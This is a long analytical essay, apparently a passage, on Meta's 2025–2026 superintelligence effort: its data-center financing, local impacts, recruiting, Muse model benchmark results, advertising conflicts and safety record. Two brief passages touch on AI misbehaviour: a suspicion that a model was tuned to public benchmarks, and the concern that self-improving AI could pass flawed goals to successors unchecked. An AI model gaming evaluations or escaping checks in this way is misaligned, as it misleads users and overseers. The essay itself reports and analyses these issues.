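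Zuckerberg's claim is better supported over a longer period. In the first nine months of 2026, Meta's operations brought in about $97 billion and its capital expenditure was about $86 billion, leaving about $11 billion. But in the first half alone, Meta also paid $8.7 billion in taxes connected with employees' stock awards and $2.7 billion in dividends. It had also stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025, so shareholders were in effect helping to pay for the data centers.

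The last quarter of 2026 will probably be worse. Meta has to spend at least another $49 billion to reach the bottom of its annual forecast, about $16 billion more than its operations generated in the third quarter. It expects revenue of at most $76 billion, an increase of $11 billion. Even if all the extra revenue turned into cash, Meta's operations would generate about $5 billion too little to cover the spending, unless the timing of some large receipts or payments helped.

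Meta had started to use outside money well before that. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture for Hyperion with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%, and each side pays its share of the $27 billion development cost, with bond investors lending much of the money. Meta rents the campus back on four-year leases that it can extend. This keeps most of the construction cost out of Meta's capital expenditure, so the totals above understate how much construction Meta has started. Meta can also leave if it turns out not to need the site, but it guaranteed part of the campus's value to the investors, who could claim a payment if Meta left early and the property had lost too much value.

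Meta also borrowed directly. It sold about $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $83.7 billion. In October 2026 it announced a new class of non-voting stock for January 2027. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) describes this as a way to raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control. Siegler had pointed out in 2025 that the other large public companies lacked this kind of control, which lets Zuckerberg keep spending when investors object.

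Zuckerberg's claim that the data centers were "all funded from the cash flow of the company" had stopped being true by October 2025, three months after he made it. His main point, that Meta could build without new investors while start-ups could not, still held up fairly well. Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026, more than its long-term debt. It could cover a gap of $20 billion a quarter for about a year without borrowing or selling any stock. A larger legal bill would shorten that time. On the day of the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over an old privacy scandal, and Meta plans to appeal.

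Investors seemed less worried than they had been a year before. The shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading despite the negative free cash flow, as buyers looked to revenue growth and the first results of the new AI products. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst whom Gerut quotes, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns. She expected capital expenditure across the technology industry to reach $790 billion in 2026, with Meta accounting for about 18%. Other companies were also spending heavily, so Meta was paying a great deal just to keep up with them.

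### What Richland Parish gets

Zuckerberg told Lessin that much of "people's energy" in the area around Hyperion was going into building it, and said, "It's great for the community." Siegler replied that it was great compared with no investment at all, but asked how it compared with a park or a zoo.

Richland Parish is a farming area of about 20,000 people, and few other employers would have brought it investment on this scale. When Meta announced the project, it expected up to 5,000 temporary construction jobs at the peak and more than 500 permanent jobs. The permanent jobs matter in a place that size, but they are few for the original $10 billion plan, which came to about $20 million per job.

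Thousands of temporary workers are good for shops, restaurants and anyone with a room to rent, but they can hurt tenants. Construction crews can often pay more than local families, which gives landlords a reason to raise rents or evict people, and a small parish has few spare homes for those who have to move.

Schools also both gain and lose. Louisiana's school districts get much of their local funding from sales taxes, so they gain when workers spend money in the parish. But a 2024 state law exempts qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on their equipment for 20 years, and servers are by far the largest purchase. At the state's 5% rate, Meta avoids $500 million in state tax on every $10 billion of exempt servers, plus the local tax. Louisiana loses that money only if Meta would have come without the exemption, and Meta could have built elsewhere. Even so, the parish will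 receive much less of the $50 billion than that figure suggests, because it gives up the tax on the most valuable equipment.

In August 2025, Louisiana's utility regulator allowed the power company Entergy to build three gas plants, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to serve Hyperion. Meta agreed to pay toward them under a 15-year contract, but gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. If Meta left when the contract ended, Entergy's other customers, including people far beyond the parish, might have to pay for plants they did not need. The three plants could supply less than half the power for a 5-gigawatt site, so Hyperion's expansion would require much more generation and could expose those customers to the same risk.

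## Whether the recruiting pitch and the idea of personal superintelligence held up

Zuckerberg also used the data centers to recruit, promising more compute per researcher than any other lab could offer. That ratio depends heavily on which people and chips one counts.

### How many chips each researcher gets

At full size, Prometheus will have about one million GPUs, or about 14,000 to 20,000 for each of the 50 to 70 people Zuckerberg wanted on the core team of Meta Superintelligence Labs. But the whole division had just under 3,000 people in October 2025, according to CNBC, which would leave about 330 GPUs each. If Meta also used half the chips to run its products, the figure would fall to about 170.

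In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis expected Meta to use a "meaningful portion" of its AI compute for its products, on recommendations and AI-generated ads. No one on the core team has 14,000 GPUs to themselves either, because a single training run can occupy much of a cluster for weeks. Researchers care more about how long their own experiments wait for chips, and the number of GPUs per researcher is only a rough guide to that.

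In September 2025, in the Access interview that Sources excerpted, Zuckerberg said he thought Meta was already far ahead of every rival in computing power per researcher. Nobody outside Meta could check this, because labs don't publish how many chips they reserve for research or how many researchers share them.

Galileo Research's estimates for May 2026 put Meta at 3.8 gigawatts and Anthropic at 5.1, so Meta would have more compute per researcher only if it had fewer than three quarters as many researchers as Anthropic. That is almost certainly true of Meta's core team but doubtful for the whole division. Zuckerberg may have been right by his own count, but a rival could also improve its ratio by counting only its best team.

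### Whether rivals could match the offer

Siegler thought compute per researcher sounded like a compelling pitch "for now at least", but expected it to turn into a race. Google and Amazon could afford to match Meta, he wrote, and Elon Musk would find the money somewhere. He also recalled that open-source AI was once supposed to be Meta's great attraction for researchers but hadn't worked.

A year later, Kan and colleagues offered a good reply. Google's cloud business rents out as much compute as it can, while Meta can keep nearly all of its own. They projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Counting only the sites they could assign to Meta Superintelligence Labs, they still expected its training compute to be comparable to that of the other two labs. With comparable compute, a smaller team would still have more per person. But Siegler's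 objection holds, because a rival could close that gap by reorganizing its staff, without buying more chips.

The heads of rival labs talked mostly about money and motives. In a memo to staff that *Wired* reported on 1 July 2025, Altman wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He said Meta had failed to get its first choices and predicted that its approach would cause deep cultural problems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the podcaster Lex Fridman later that month that Meta was not at the frontier, so its spending was probably rational, but that some things mattered more than money. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on the Big Technology podcast that many of his staff had turned Meta down. He thought it unfair to pay one person ten times more than an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked them, so he refused to match Meta's offers individually.

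All three were trying to keep their own employees, so their low opinion of Meta's offers is not strong evidence. Altman's prediction about culture is more useful because it can be compared with what happened.

### Who joined and who left

Meta quickly assembled a team of about the size Zuckerberg had described. The core group, TBD Lab, sat next to his desk, where Heath saw a couple of dozen researchers in September 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* that the group had about 50 members. Later recruits included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines.

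Ethan Knight resigned from the core team after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. Two other AI researchers, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, left Meta without starting at TBD Lab. In August 2025 Meta froze hiring for its AI division and split the staff into four groups: TBD Lab, products, infrastructure and longer-term research. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared TBD Lab. In November Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's long-term AI research group in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

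Some evidence supports Altman. Meta hired three members of OpenAI's compute team in April 2026, and by July one had quit over what Kan and colleagues called culture issues in the infrastructure organization. They also wrote that letting top researchers leave could be a death sentence for the lab, but they described this as a future danger, so the core team had evidently not collapsed in its first year.

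None of this shows how much the compute mattered to recruits, because Meta also offered them enormous pay. Knight's quick return to OpenAI suggests that compute and pay together were not always enough to keep them.

The small team also needed a lot of help. In late May 2026, during a round of layoffs and restructuring, Meta announced that about 3,000 engineers would work full time creating tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task has to be realistic, and hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that the model never succeeds. Mechanize, a start-up that sells such tasks, expects an engineer paid more than $400,000 a year to make one good task a week.

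Meta also began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to base tasks on real office work. After a backlash, it strengthened privacy protections and let people pause the tracking for 30 minutes. Kan and colleagues considered the data program Meta's most underrated advantage. The program also complicates Zuckerberg's case for a very small team, because although a few people may design the training, about 60 times as many make the material for it.

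### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, and The Decoder reported that this put it in the top five. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), a Meta executive said the model was competitive but not a new state of the art. Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two open Chinese models from about the same time, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They wrote that one could call it a step backward, since Llama 3 had been the best open model when it came out.

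Meta's models then improved quickly. Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version, ranked third on the Intelligence Index in September, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The ranked variant was available only to Meta's partners.

Meta then released Muse Wonder on 12 October, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, for subscribers to its coding tool. It called both frontier models. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

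That high ranking lasted two weeks. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that bases 60% of the score on tests whose questions or answers are not public. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored no more than 50, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57. Meta's model led one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf, which counts for 5% of the total.

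A fall like this can mean that a developer tuned its model to the public tests, as critics suspected Meta of doing with Llama 4, but it isn't proof. The new index gives a quarter of its weight to science, whereas Meta had concentrated on personal and professional tasks. The best open Chinese model also fell, from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

The table shows scores on the new index. They come from Artificial Analysis in October and from two of its November articles, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above all the models in the table. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra's 57 plus the newer model's 5-point gain.

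| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |

Muse Wonder was also expensive for what it could do. It cost $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. But Meta's small model, Muse Ember, was the cheapest model to score 36 or higher, at $0.14 per task.

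A second ranking puts the same labs on top. SemiAnalysis tested models on 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place with 10.9%. SemiAnalysis had written in July that Meta might well be ahead of Google within six months. By late November it had admitted it was wrong to predict Google's decline.

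Outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's progress came from compute per researcher. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, and credited changes to the model's design, training and data selection. More chips per person may have helped researchers find those changes, but so may better researchers. Meta wrote in its launch post for Muse Wonder that larger base models improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. That improvement depends on total compute, however many people share it. The 3,000 engineers also contributed.

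A high ratio was clearly not enough to put Meta ahead. If Zuckerberg was right in September 2025, Meta already had the highest ratio of any lab, yet fourteen months later labs with lower ratios had better models. In Meta's defense, most of Prometheus was not yet running in 2025, and the lab had started from the failure of Llama 4. Meta did well to get within reach of the leaders in just over a year, but it did not pass them.

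### Who a personal superintelligence would work for

Many people disliked the idea of Meta succeeding. The software developer Manton Reece quoted Zuckerberg's Threads post and wrote, "Ad-based businesses will always be misaligned with human needs." He said Meta was the last company he wanted to have this power.

The conflict could arise because a personal assistant is useful when it has information about what its user wants, fears and can afford, and advertisers would pay for the same information. Someone who asks the assistant for help with loneliness might be better off calling a friend, but Meta earns more if they stay in the app.

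The best reply is that advertising makes a service free. Billions of people can't or won't pay for a subscription, and an assistant that only the rich can afford also fails many human needs. Subscriptions create bad incentives too, since a company can flatter users to keep them subscribed. An ad can also help someone who is already looking for the product. "Always" is therefore too strong, and much depends on whether Meta keeps the assistant's data about users separate from its advertising business.

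It has not done so. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose the ads and posts they see, though it said it would exclude subjects such as health, religion and politics. Axios reported that Muse Spark's shopping mode combines the model with data on users' interests and behavior. Meta's legal troubles also support Reece's view. Meta reached a settlement over teenagers' mental health, and the $25 billion New Mexico penalty that Gerut describes concerns the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained Facebook users' data. A jury found more than 43 million violations. An appeal may succeed, and the settlement was not a verdict, but given this record, Meta has to show that its assistant puts the user first.

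Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found Zuckerberg's mission "strangely small" for its cost. Altman talked about human flourishing and Hassabis about the secrets of the universe, while Zuckerberg seemed to offer smart glasses that would make people better friends. She asked whether Meta should at least mention curing cancer, and whether even the best-paid researchers needed a mission that inspired them.

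Zuckerberg had partly answered this two weeks earlier. He told Lessin that when the internet was new, people asked whether it was for productivity or entertainment, and it turned out to be for everything. A superintelligence in private hands could work on cancer if its owner wanted it to. There is also some merit in a company not deciding for everyone which problems matter.

Zuckerberg's own examples didn't require superintelligence. An assistant that follows up on five points from a conversation needs a good memory and permission to send messages, and a cheap model could probably do it. Serving everyone would be expensive, though. If a billion people each gave Muse Ember one task a day at $0.14, the cost would be about $51 billion a year. With Muse Wonder, it would be about $2.5 trillion. Everyday requests are simpler than test questions, so the real figures would be lower, but the difference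 in cost explains why Meta can't simply give everyone its best model.

### What Meta has shipped

The products Meta has released under this label are useful and fairly conventional. Muse Spark powers the Meta AI app and website. Heath tried the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses when he visited in September 2025, so the display that Zuckerberg had described to Lessin as a future step existed two months later. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that people can run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private personal assistants. This partly answers Reece, because a user who runs the model at home does not have to share the conversation with Meta.

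Wang was still describing personal agents as an upcoming product in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A month later Meta called Muse Wonder "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". The model is supposed to remember what matters to a user across conversations and keep working on a hard goal when its first approach fails. Meta offered it first to programmers, through a paid interface and a coding tool, then planned to bring it to subscribers of its Muse assistant before other users. Meta's launch post emphasized law, finance, health and software. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had contrasted Meta with labs that wanted to automate economically productive work, but by October 2026 Meta was selling much the same kind of product as those labs.

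### The risks nobody raised

Zuckerberg told Lessin that Meta was especially focused on "the self-improvement loop", which gave her an obvious opportunity to ask about the dangers of superintelligence. Many safety researchers worry about this loop because if AI systems design their successors faster than people can check the work, a flaw in one system's goals could pass to the next before anyone notices.

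Meta did have a safety policy at the time. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it committed to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk Meta could not reduce. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control over a system that improves itself, even though Zuckerberg gave self-improvement as his reason for the whole effort.

On 17 July 2025, three days after the interview, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published safety grades for seven AI companies. A panel of AI researchers and governance specialists gave Meta a D overall. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company did better than a D on planning for existential risks.

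The next day Meta said it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, including loss of control. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as Musk's xAI did, even if Kaplan's complaint was fair about the other chapters, on transparency and copyright.

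In August 2025 *Reuters* revealed an internal Meta document whose rules had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those rules. This was a failure in the kind of personal companion that Zuckerberg wanted to give everyone, though it had little to do with superintelligence.

In October 2025 thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The ban would have applied to the whole industry and stopped the project Zuckerberg had described to Lessin.

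Meta has since said more about safety. It published an evaluation report with Muse Wonder and included a safety section in the launch post, where it wrote that the model checks with the user before taking important actions. That is a sensible safeguard against an assistant's mistakes, but it does little about a user with bad intentions, who would approve the action. Zuckerberg's answer is that many people's agents would keep one another in check, but this works only where defense is about as easy as attack. A person who releases a dangerous virus needs to succeed only once, and other people's assistants, however capable, would still need time to make and distribute a vaccine.
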